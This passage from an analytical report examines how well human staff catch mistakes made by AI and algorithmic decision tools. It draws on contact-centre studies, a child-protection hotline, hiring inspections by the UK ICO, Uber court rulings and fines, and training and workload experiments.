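Workers seem to have repaired the technical failures, though this took some extra time. They did much worse when they took over chats with frustrated customers. Wang and colleagues found that these takeovers came late in the chat and that workers then put in less effort. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with about 10 in the other two groups, and a language model rated them as asking for less information and taking less initiative. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, says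 in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers know how hard it is to win back an angry customer and therefore try less. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative did so earlier, when customers were still fairly calm.

Matching can only make chats alike in how they began. Customers in the frustration group had all become frustrated, while many in the matched chats probably stayed calm, so even an excellent worker would expect lower ratings from the frustration group. The 0.93-point fall in ratings therefore combines the effects of the AI's failure, the late takeover and the kind of customer or problem that leads to frustration. Workers may also have chosen to step in where they thought they could still help. Early takeover may well be better, but a proper test would require alerting workers earlier in randomly chosen chats.

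In the trial, workers started about 19% of the takeovers themselves, and the algorithms triggered the rest. Workers therefore noticed some problems before the algorithms did, even while looking after other customers. Their detection rate is unknown because nobody recorded how many chats needed a person.

The algorithms checked for frustration and for requests that the AI could not handle, but a wrong answer may involve neither. The lender's AI could wrongly tell a borrower that she does not qualify for a deferral, and she might thank it and leave, so the chat would not be flagged. The chats without a takeover probably include some such mistakes, although their customers were no more likely to come back than customers served only by a worker.

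### Adherence at a software company

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of an agent-assist tool, uses data on 5,172 support staff at a large company that sells business software. Most of them worked in the Philippines and helped small American businesses with technical problems in chats of about 40 minutes. The tool was based on an early GPT model and trained on past chats, with more weight given to those of the best staff. It suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents.

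The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, and 1,636 staff had access to it during the study. Each first attended a three-hour online training session. Managers decided when each person attended, so the order was not random. The researchers compared the change in each person's work after gaining access with the change over the same months among colleagues without access. Access raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average but did not significantly change customer satisfaction or the share of problems solved.

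Brynjolfsson and colleagues also measured adherence, the share of suggestions that a person followed. The tool's supplier counted a suggestion as followed if the person copied it or typed something very similar. Average adherence was 38%, and the middle half of the monthly figures lay between 23% and 50%. The fifth of staff with the lowest adherence in their first month became about 10% more productive, while the fifth with the highest gained close to 25%.

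The link between adherence and improvement doesn't show that staff should follow more suggestions. The researchers note that staff who adhered more may have been improving for other reasons, or may have been the ones for whom the suggestions were most useful. The supplier's measure also counts agreement as adherence, so an experienced employee who would have typed "Have you tried restarting the program?" anyway is counted as having followed the tool.

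Adherence rose over the following months, most of all among people who had followed few suggestions at first, perhaps because they learned that the suggestions were useful. The most skilled staff increased their adherence as quickly as everyone else, even though the share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction both fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool may have distracted these staff, or that they may have relied on it too much, accepting adequate suggestions when they could have written better replies themselves.

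This is suggestive evidence of over-reliance in real service work, but it does not show that staff accepted wrong advice, because a suggestion can be correct and still be worse than what the best employee would have written. Regression to the mean is also a concern. The researchers found no strong sign of it in the number of problems solved per hour, but they do not report the same check for customer satisfaction.

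The study also provides rare evidence of what staff had learned from the tool, because the tool sometimes failed for minutes or hours and they had to work without suggestions. During these outages, staff who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before receiving it. This benefit grew with exposure to the tool and appeared among staff who had followed many suggestions from the start, but not among those who had usually disregarded them.

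Staff therefore retained something from the tool when its suggestions were unavailable. But outages were rare, the estimates are imprecise, and the researchers could measure only how long these chats took, not whether staff solved the problem. Someone who had learned a wrong answer from the tool could also give it faster. The outages also cannot show whether staff had become better at judging suggestions, because there were none to judge.

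For problems that were equally common overall, the tool shortened chats by 15% on the topics an employee had met least often and by 10% on the topics the employee knew best. Judging by the laboratory results on knowledge of the task, staff would probably also be least likely to notice a wrong suggestion on the unfamiliar topics, where the tool helped them most.

### Good suggestions that did not help

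*The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises an experiment in which Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas studied 138 service staff in more than 250,000 conversations. Staff who received suggested replies answered customers 22% faster and sent more messages, and customers' messages became more positive. New staff gained the most. According to the *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, the data cover December 2020 to November 2021, staff gained access to the suggestions at different times, and the supplier did not update the model during the study.

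When customers had complained repeatedly, the suggestions helped staff reply faster but barely improved the customers' mood, because the complaints came from continuing faults such as recurring delivery problems. An employee checking a suggested reply might have found it accurate and polite, but the customer needed somebody to deal with the fault, and editing the reply would not have achieved that.

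Very fast replies did harm when an employee took over from a chatbot that had failed to help the customer. Customers suspected that they were still talking to a machine, and a longer delay improved their mood. A measure of adherence would count these fast replies as suggestions that staff had followed, and would not show the harm. To avoid it, staff needed to know what had happened before the customer reached them.

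### Why adherence says little about caught mistakes

Staff can ignore a suggestion without judging whether it is right. They may have finished typing before it appeared, prefer their own wording or never look at it. To correct a suggestion, they must notice the mistake and give the customer a better answer. The studies of Alibaba's assistant and the software company counted whether staff used the tool's text, which does not show whether they noticed mistakes or gave better answers.

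In the loan case, a log of which suggestions employees used would not show whether the tool's mistakes were corrected. Suppose the tool wrongly drafts a refusal, and the employee ignores the draft but writes a refusal in her own words. The log shows an unused suggestion, although the wrong decision went through. If another employee sends the suggested question "Are you asking about a late payment?" and the borrower replies that she has lost her job, the borrower has corrected the mistake, but the log shows only that the employee followed the tool. At Alibaba, workers could send the diagnosis to the customer in much the same way, so customers may have caught some of the errors that workers missed.

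Edits to suggestions are also hard to interpret. Alibaba's workers edited about a fifth of the suggestions they used, but the published figures do not distinguish changes to the greeting from changes to the remedy offered.

High adherence and good average results can also occur together when nobody catches anything. Imagine 1,000 requests to a lender. Staff without a tool decide 80% of them correctly, and a new tool is right on 90%. For simplicity, assume that staff are right 80% of the time whenever they ignore the tool, whether or not its suggestion was right. Four teams might then produce these results:

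| Team | Right suggestions followed | Wrong suggestions followed | Adherence | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no tool | – | – | – | 800 |
| Follows suggestions at random | 360 | 40 | 40% | 840 |
| Follows only right suggestions | 400 | 0 | 40% | 880 |
| Follows everything | 900 | 100 | 100% | 900 |

All three teams with the tool do better than the team without it, so each would look like a success in a trial against unaided staff. Yet the team with the best result catches no mistakes. The other two teams using it follow its suggestions equally often, but one cannot tell right suggestions from wrong ones and the other never follows a wrong one. A manager who saw only how often each team followed suggestions and its average result could not tell which team to trust with an unusual case.

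Low adherence is just as hard to interpret. Alibaba's workers left the assistant unused in nearly four fifths of their chats. They may have been judging carefully when to use it, or paying it no attention. The small difference between matching and mismatched suggestions gives more support to inattention, but the category measure is too crude to settle the question.

The studies provide even less evidence about explanations, because none of them varied what staff saw about the basis of a suggestion. Everyone with Alibaba's assistant could see a diagnosis as well as a solution, and the software company's tool offered links to documents. These features might have helped staff to judge the suggestions, but no group received the same suggestions without them, so the results show only the effect of a whole tool compared with no tool.

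A company could learn more without planting errors in real customers' cases. It could give document links to a random half of its staff and have experienced reviewers judge a sample of suggestions afterwards, using the facts that emerged in each conversation. The reviewers would need to judge the suggestions without knowing what the employee had done. The company could then compare how often each group corrected wrong suggestions and how often it rejected right ones. The sample would have to be large if the tool made few mistakes.

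### Newer tools and review by a supervisor

The tools in these studies are old, which limits what we can conclude from them about current ones. The software company study and Zhang and Narayandas's study covered systems from 2020 and 2021. Alibaba's two trials took place in 2024, although the papers about them date from 2026. Language models have improved greatly since then, so a current tool would probably give better suggestions. Staff might also check those suggestions less, as the recruiters with the more accurate tool did, and none of the four studies shows how well staff would catch the remaining mistakes.

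*Building Caddy* (2025), from SCVO, the umbrella body for Scottish charities, describes a more recent British tool, an assistant for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice. An adviser puts a question to Caddy, which drafts an answer from trusted sources such as the government's website. A supervisor reviews the draft before the adviser receives it. According to Stanford Law School, a pilot in six local offices measured the accuracy of the answers and the time saved.

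This arrangement requires someone to judge every answer, which Alibaba's one-click design did not. If the charity records the supervisors' decisions and corrections, it can count how often they reject a draft and look into why. Approval doesn't prove that an answer is right, because supervisors can also be too trusting. They also depend on what the adviser has typed. If the adviser asks whether a borrower in stable employment can defer a payment, the supervisor may approve an answer that is correct for the question but wrong for a client who lost her job nine days ago.

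## Records of overrides, court cases and inspections

The contact-centre studies did not record which suggestions were wrong, but researchers could identify wrong scores at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff take calls from people who suspect that a child is being abused or neglected, and decide whether a social worker should investigate. Like loan servicers, they have a caller, a file and a recommendation to consider. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, and it later discovered that a software fault had made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) examined whether staff had followed the wrong scores.

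### A fault in a child-protection score

The tool uses county records to estimate, for each child, the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home and the risk that somebody will call the hotline about the child again. Staff see the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the case also carries a "mandatory" label. Staff can still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

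Because of the fault, database queries sometimes returned zeros instead of the real figures, so the tool could miss a family's history with the authorities. Some other inputs changed later for ordinary reasons, such as when a different adult turned out to be the suspected perpetrator. The researchers recalculated the scores from corrected data, and most were the same as the ones staff had seen or close to them. The analysis covered 11,802 calls and left out those where staff had no discretion, such as reports of sexual abuse.

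Staff took some account of the tool. They sent about 45% of cases for investigation both before and after its introduction, but they chose different cases. With the tool, they investigated 71% of the cases whose recalculated score called for the mandatory label, up from 58%.

Staff did not follow the scores blindly, because they treated cases with the same displayed score differently. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Where the mandatory label should have appeared, they investigated about the same share of cases whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Staff seem to have avoided most of the omission errors that the missing warnings could easily have caused.

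Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 34% of all cases labelled mandatory, and 43% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Among lower scores, they treated those that were too high much like correct ones.

The difference between 43% and 34% is modest. If a fifth of the labels were mistakes, staff overrode 43% of the mistaken labels and about 32% of the others, a ratio of about 1.35, well below the break-even ratio of 4. This calculation is too harsh on the staff because it treats the recalculated label as the right answer. The county expected them to weigh things the score left out, including what the caller said and whether anyone had investigated the family recently, so they could have good reason not to send a social worker even when a score of 19 was calculated correctly.

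Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. The staff had evidently picked out families who needed help. But no social worker visited the families the staff turned away, so De-Arteaga and colleagues could not count the mistakes in that group.

The records also don't show that anyone realised the scores were wrong. An employee could open the file, find several earlier reports and order an investigation, avoiding the tool's mistake without noticing it. This protects the child just as well as noticing the mistake would, but only while staff keep opening the file.

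The tool displayed a score with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff did well partly because they could still see the original records, and partly because they had learned the job without a score. An explanation might have exposed the fault, since a line such as "earlier reports: 0" would look odd beside a file that contained six. The researchers warn that it might also have persuaded staff that they didn't need to open the file. Everyone had the same display, so the study cannot show whether an explanation would have helped or harmed, nor whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

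### Clerks who rarely changed a profile

Poland's job centres had a very different record. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks interviewed each person, entered the answers and could change the resulting profile. Jędrzej Niklas, writing in 2019 for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, reported that clerks changed the profile in fewer than one case in a hundred. Niklas attributed this to lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the process was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling rules in 2018, and the government then abandoned the system.

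The working conditions make it plausible that Allegheny County's hotline staff thought for themselves more than the Polish clerks did, but comparing this figure with the county's 34% can't establish that. The 34% covers only the cases with the most serious label, while the Polish figure covers every profile. Clerks also entered the answers themselves, so they could have changed an answer to avoid an unhelpful profile without the change being logged as an override. Most importantly, researchers recalculated the hotline scores, but no one did this for the Polish profiles, so the number of wrong profiles is unknown.

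### What an override rate leaves open

Suppose a lender's tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 10% of them wrong, and staff override 1%. Even if all ten overrides are correct, 90 mistakes go through. If the overrides are no better than random, about 99 do. If only 1% of the recommendations were wrong, ten overrides could catch every mistake. The override rate is 1% in both cases, so a manager who doesn't know the tool's error rate can't tell a team that catches every mistake from one that catches at most a tenth of them.

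To find out, the lender has to look at recommendations that staff accepted as well as those they rejected. Imagine a month with 10,000 recommendations to grant or refuse, of which staff override 100. Experienced reviewers examine all 100 overrides, plus 300 of the 9,900 accepted recommendations chosen at random. They find that 60 of the overrides were correct and that 12 of the 300 accepted recommendations, or 4%, were wrong. The estimates for the whole month are then:

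| | Staff accepted | Staff overrode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation right** | 9,504 | 40 | 9,544 |
| **Recommendation wrong** | 396 | 60 | 456 |

The detection rate is 60 out of 456, or about 13%, and the false-override rate is 40 out of 9,544, or about 0.4%. Review did some good, because staff corrected 20 more decisions than they spoiled, but they missed nearly seven of every eight mistakes. If the lender had examined only the overrides, it would have seen that most were correct and might have concluded that review was working well.

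A sample of 300 gives only a rough estimate. If it contains 12 mistakes, the true rate among accepted recommendations could be roughly 2% to 7%, and the detection rate could be between about 8% and 23%. Even if the sample contained no mistakes, the true rate could still be 1%, or 99 missed mistakes in the month. The more accurate the tool, the more cases the lender has to check. It can save effort by sampling refusals more heavily than grants, since a missed mistake in a refusal does more harm, and then weighting the results to match the actual proportions of refusals and grants.

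The second review also needs better evidence than the account, which still lists the borrower's employment as stable. The call recording would reveal the job loss if she mentioned it. If she did not, the lender would have to phone a random sample of refused borrowers and ask whether anything had changed. Reviewers should also form their own view before they see the tool's recommendation.

### Managers who only glanced at the red candidates

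An override log can also hide whole groups of people whose cases get almost no review. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found this when it examined how employers use software to score job applicants. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* (2026), most employers believed the software only supported their decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward. But the evidence indicated that, in practice, employers were letting the software make decisions on its own.

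One case study describes a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green and lets the manager read their answers. The manager was trained to review every score, but concentrated on the green candidates, looked at some of the amber ones and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concluded that the manager had rubber-stamped the red rejections, so the software had effectively made those decisions alone. In the same process, a person did weigh up the green candidates' scores, profiles and answers.

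The employer's instructions would not reveal this, and an override rate might not either. Suppose 200 people apply, and the tool marks 40 green, 60 amber and 100 red. The manager reads the green applications carefully and turns down 12 of them. The override rate across all applicants is 6%, which looks like active review. But if ten of the red candidates deserved an interview, the manager has missed all ten. Breaking down the overrides by colour would show that none concerned a red candidate.

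A busy manager may think it sensible to concentrate on the green candidates, because the one open post can be filled from the top of the list. The rejected applicants lose out, and, as with refused deferrals, nobody finds out how they would have done. A lender's staff might likewise examine a recommendation to grant because the lender's money is at stake, but confirm refusals quickly because those hurt the caller instead.

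The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates, and employers could not consistently show what they had done to stop managers relying too much on scores when there were many applications. Its inspection is good evidence that actual reviews can differ from written procedures, but it did not measure how many rejections were mistaken. Hiring also differs from service work in an important way, because applicants are not there to object when a manager rejects them, as a borrower on the phone would be.

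### What companies report about their own checking

Survey results are more positive. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. Only 2% reported no oversight.

These answers may be honest and still reveal little. A company can say yes whether it checks one output in a hundred or all of them, and its answer doesn't show how many mistakes the checks find. The person who fills in the survey may know the official procedure better than what staff do when they are busy. The employers that the regulator inspected also thought their managers were reviewing candidates, and many would presumably have said so in a survey.

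Figures on automation also depend on how organisations describe their own systems. Only 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024, rising to 10% of large ones. The ICO notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support", and takes this as a sign that people often remain involved. However, its own recruitment inspection suggests that some of those people may be doing very little.

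Financial firms, the closest of these groups to the lender, report much more automation. Bank of England research cited by the ICO found that 75% used AI in 2024 and that 55% of their AI applications involved automated decisions, although only 2% of those applications were fully autonomous. Some uses, including some credit decisions, seriously affect customers. If a person has some part in the other 98%, what that person does matters a great deal, but the survey figures do not show it.

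Zinc, which sells background checks, surveyed 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff, and 37% said they automated rejections entirely. Zinc has a commercial interest in the subject, but respondents had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

### The Uber drivers and the risk team

A court can demand evidence for company claims that a survey has to accept. Four drivers went to court in Amsterdam after Uber permanently closed their accounts for alleged fraud. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, Uber argued that its software only raised suspicions, which a specialised team then investigated thoroughly. Another law firm, BDK Advokati, reports in *Uber judgment* that two members of the risk team took the final step, and that internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output. In 2021 the lower court accepted that this was real human involvement.

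The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. Turner (2023), a lawyer who assisted the drivers, quotes its finding that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". The court held that Uber had made the decisions about three of the four drivers solely by automated means.

The judges looked for signs that the reviewers could change the outcome. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków investigated each case by hand after the software raised a signal. But according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court saw no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted drivers after a temporary block and based the final decision on the conversation. The court reached the opposite conclusion about the fourth driver because Uber had interviewed that driver in person before closing the account, which BDK Advokati reports made human intervention sufficiently plausible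 to the court.

A conversation can bring out a fact that neither the software nor its reviewers have, as with the unrecorded job loss. The fourth driver still lost the account after the interview, so a real review can end without an override.

The court found that Uber had not shown how its staff influenced the decisions. This does not mean that the Kraków team never disagreed with the software, or that the three drivers were innocent. Records of flagged drivers whom the team had cleared might have helped the company, but they would not have shown how many wrongly flagged drivers the team had failed to clear.

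Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), points out that the court granted a right to information about an automated decision's logic only when the decision was made solely by automated means. Because Uber could not show that a person had really reviewed the decisions about three of the drivers, those three, but not the fourth, were entitled to learn which factors had counted and how much weight they carried. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply, and Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, records a penalty of 584,000 euros.

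### The 825 million euro fine

In a separate case in August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, 824,990,000 euros, mainly for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. A complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers led to the investigation. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026), a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), Uber's system temporarily blocked accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and permanently closed accounts whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions.

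This fine rests on the Dutch authority's finding that no one reviewed the decisions before the accounts were blocked, not on a finding that reviewers were careless. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, which worked with the Dutch authority, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions. In the earlier court case, a review existed on paper but had no proven effect. A driver might get an account back after complaining to a person, but would already have lost income.

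An Uber spokesperson told Reuters that the fine was disproportionate and that company policy included human reviews and ways for drivers to contest decisions (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, 2026). The EDPB states that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and that no court has yet given a final decision.

### Allegations about UnitedHealth's care predictions

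Staff may also follow a tool because their managers require it. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, in a federal court in Minnesota over a tool called nH Predict. The tool estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The families allege that the company used these estimates to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary, and that it disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from the estimates. The health news outlet STAT reported the same month that managers at naviHealth, the subsidiary responsible, had set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days.

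UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that the company bases coverage on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims but let two proceed, breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

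If there was such a target and it applied to each patient, an employee would have had less than five hours of leeway on a 20-day prediction. If it applied to an average, the employee could have allowed one patient a longer stay only if other patients' stays were shorter. In either case, the small gap between predictions and actual stays would reflect the target as well as the quality of the predictions, so UnitedHealth could not use it as evidence that staff had independently agreed with the tool.

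The complaint also alleges an error rate of over 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, but states that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean about 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so these reversals are weak evidence about the other 9,980 denials. Those may have been mostly right or mostly wrong, and only a review of a random sample of them could show which.

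## Training, work targets and the freedom to override

If the allegations about nH Predict are true, an employee who thought a patient needed longer care than the tool predicted risked discipline for acting on that judgment. Better training would not have helped that employee, just as more authority would not help someone who can't tell a wrong refusal from a right one. Training mainly affects whether staff notice mistakes, while working conditions affect whether they look for mistakes and dare to correct them.

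### Learning to use a tool and learning its limits

Training can teach staff how to use a tool, including where suggestions appear, how to edit them and how to word a question. It can also cover the mistakes the tool tends to make, the information it lacks and the grounds on which staff may overrule it. The support staff at the American software company attended a three-hour online session before they received their tool and then solved problems faster, which shows that they had learned to use it but not that they could spot its mistakes. Training staff to review recommendations can also fail. The employer in the ICO's case study trained its hiring manager to review every score, but the manager still only glanced at the candidates marked red.

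Teaching people what a tool does well makes them follow it more. In *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2022), participants played service workers who made recommendations to customers with an algorithm's help. They generally relied on it very little, although doing so improved their performance. Teaching them about the algorithm increased their reliance, especially when the teaching described its benefits in general terms.

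That was a useful lesson for people who were ignoring good advice. But describing the benefits doesn't teach people to recognise a bad suggestion, so it probably makes them more likely to accept any suggestion, good or bad. If a lender's staff already confirm nearly every refusal the AI recommends, the same lesson could lead them to confirm more wrong ones.

### Practice with planted failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared warning people about a tool's failures with letting them experience some. Twenty-four engineering students, one of whom the researchers later excluded, ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and other readings, but they had to click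 to see each reading, which disappeared after ten seconds. They also did two smaller tasks at the same time.

The researchers warned every student that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During an hour of practice, the aid failed to report two of ten faults for half of the students, and the experimenter gave these students feedback on how well they had detected faults. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth of 14 faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

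At the first missed alarm, 80% of the students who had received only the warning overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with failures. At the second, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned students had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in practice. The percentages imply only about ten people in each group, so the exact size of each difference means little, but the first is too large to be easily explained by chance.

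Practice with missed alarms reduced omission errors but not commission errors. About three quarters of all the students carried out the wrong repair that the aid recommended, with almost no difference between the groups. Earlier in the test, the students who avoided this mistake had checked 89% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, while those who made it had checked 49%. But a fifth of those who made it did so even though they had looked at every reading needed to prove the aid wrong.

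Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment in which the aid instead gave wrong diagnoses during practice. Participants then checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't look at the system any more often while the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed. If a lender's practice calls contain only wrong refusals, staff may learn to question refusals and still miss the caller whose hardship the tool never flagged. Practice calls need to include both wrong refusals and cases of hardship that the tool misses.

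What people see first also matters. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the first ten AI suggestions were all correct. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, explains that this was meant to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 suggestions were wrong, and participants' accuracy on those fell sharply. Showing new staff only a tool's successes during induction could have much the same effect, though the experiment had no comparison group that saw early failures.

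The spacecraft test took place on the same day as the practice, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites research on a related method, exposing people to weakened forms of misinformation so that they resist it later. That resistance declined after about 13 days without a reminder. If the benefit of practice with planted failures declines at a similar rate, an annual course would leave staff unprepared for most of the year.

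In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Training can still be useful without preventing it entirely. The drop from 80% to 18% would be worthwhile in a contact centre even if it lasted only until the first real failure, because that failure would mean a borrower being refused a deferral.

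### Weak spots and feedback

A lender could also tell staff which mistakes its tool tends to make. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tested whether such teaching helps people predict when a language model will fail. Their predictions improved for questions from ten subjects and got worse for four, perhaps because some descriptions of failure were harder to apply to a given question. Staff could easily apply "The tool sometimes applies the car-loan rule to mortgages", since they can see which kind of loan the caller has, but "The tool is weak on unusual hardship" would leave them guessing. The experiment measured how well people predicted failures, not whether they would override a wrong answer.

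People also need to know how good their own judgment is. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) told participants how accurate an algorithm was and gave them training and summary feedback that let them assess their own skill. Comparing their skill with the algorithm's accuracy encouraged participants to rely on it selectively. For refused deferrals, a lender would have to create such feedback from experienced reviewers' judgments of past cases.

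Learning a job with the tool switched on may also help. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports an experiment on cancer diagnosis that compared novices trained with an AI's help and novices trained without it. When both groups later worked with the AI, those who had trained with it went against its right recommendations less often. The result for its wrong recommendations depended on the cut-off used to define the AI's classification. The novices who had trained with the AI went against its mistakes significantly more often when the cut-off was a 95% probability of malignancy, but another cut-off showed no difference. The evidence for fewer false overrides is therefore firmer than the evidence for a better detection rate.

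### Courses in AI literacy

Courses in AI literacy teach people about language models in general, not how one particular tool behaves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of doctors who had taken a 20-hour course of this kind. Planted errors still lowered their reasoning scores by 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained doctors, so whether the course helped is unknown.

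KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a notice for a talk at a Saudi university, credits a structured AI-literacy course with raising diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. The figure seems to come from the trial that Akhtar et al. (2025) registered as *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, which can't show what the training added. Every doctor in that design received at least ten hours of training, and the comparison was between those with and without ChatGPT, so the trial measures how much ChatGPT helps trained doctors.

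Teaching students about AI has had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. A 2025 preprint it cites, by Puppart and Aru, reports that a short course did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations (commission errors). Both findings can be true, because a student may use a chatbot more thoughtfully and still believe a wrong answer.

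Warnings about particular cases can help even people who have taken a course. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 AI-trained doctors considered six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating based on the average assessment of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, though the true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case warnings together, so it can't separate their effects.

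The traffic light could well help a lender catch a refusal that cites the car-loan rule for a mortgage. But if a borrower explained that she had lost her job, the light would probably still be green, because three more models reading the same account would also find "stable employment".

### Customer load and speed bonuses

Staff who know a tool's weak spots still need time to act on that knowledge. Glock points out in *Job autonomy torn back and forth* that service workers' control over their own work depends partly on the company's strategy and its use of technology. A queue of customers reduces that control further.

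In *Algorithm Reliance, Fast and Slow*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider asked participants to recommend jokes to simulated customers. Participants saw how a customer had rated four jokes, then picked one of eight others. Some could click a button to see an algorithm's choice. In the busy version, a new customer joined the queue every eight seconds on average. Participants earned more when customers liked the jokes and less the longer customers spent in the queue. The study had roughly 400 participants, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*

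According to the published abstract of *Algorithm Reliance*, participants were more willing to take the algorithm's advice when it was better and when the queue was busier. Participants with the better algorithm made better recommendations than people who had none, while those with the worse algorithm made slightly worse ones. Only the better algorithm saved time, and only when the queue was busy, because in other conditions participants spent time deciding whether to use it. In the later rounds, busy participants with the better algorithm increasingly accepted its choice by default.

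This was sensible for jokes, because the algorithm used the same four ratings that participants could see, so they had no information that it lacked. A borrower on the phone may have information that the algorithm lacks, and an employee in a hurry may end the call before it comes up. The experiment gives good evidence that pressure makes people readier to accept advice. It gives much less evidence on whether pressure makes them worse at telling right advice from wrong, which would determine how much it harms borrowers when staff are busy.

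Snyder and colleagues found in their earlier paper that the effect of load grew over time, because busier participants served more customers and so got more feedback about the algorithm. Much of the feedback in a contact centre is different. Staff learn at once that accepting a recommended refusal ends the call sooner, but they may never learn that the refusal was wrong.

Keppler, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that leaders have to think about whether an algorithm is there mainly to make workers faster or more accurate. When there is a handling-time target, speed tends to take priority. Suppose an employee takes 40 calls a day with a target average of six minutes, and an override adds five minutes for questions, notes and talking to a supervisor. One override adds 7.5 seconds to the day's average, and four add half a minute. An employee who is already near the limit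 can see that a fourth override might push them over it. The lender could exclude calls with an override from the average, but some staff would then be tempted to use overrides to hide slow calls.

### Answering for a check

Khanh Le of Auckland University of Technology and Werner Kunz of the University of Massachusetts Boston studied what happens when nobody holds staff responsible for checking AI output. Their paper, *When humans stop thinking* (2026), defines AI complacency as intentionally neglecting to validate AI output, even when it contains errors. Across six experiments, 1,370 participants imagined themselves in a service job and reviewed AI output that contained planted mistakes. The researchers told some participants to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager, and told others that a basic check would do and that no manager would review the result.

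In one experiment, 160 retail workers checked an AI summary of customer reviews. The summary wrongly stated that customers had liked the colour options. Workers who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and each extra point of complacency was associated with about 70% higher odds of approving the wrong summary.

Accountability had only a weak link to approval through complacency. Along this path, a one-point decrease in accountability was associated with about 12% higher odds of approving the mistake, which would raise a 50% chance to 53%. Apart from this path, accountability had no significant effect on approval, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The analyses also appear to use participants' own ratings of how accountable they felt, not the instructions that the researchers assigned at random, so the link may arise because conscientious people both feel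 more accountable and check more.

In the retail results, workers who felt readier to use AI did not report being more complacent, but each extra point of readiness roughly doubled their odds of approving the wrong summary. Staff who feel confident after training may therefore still not have learned to catch errors.

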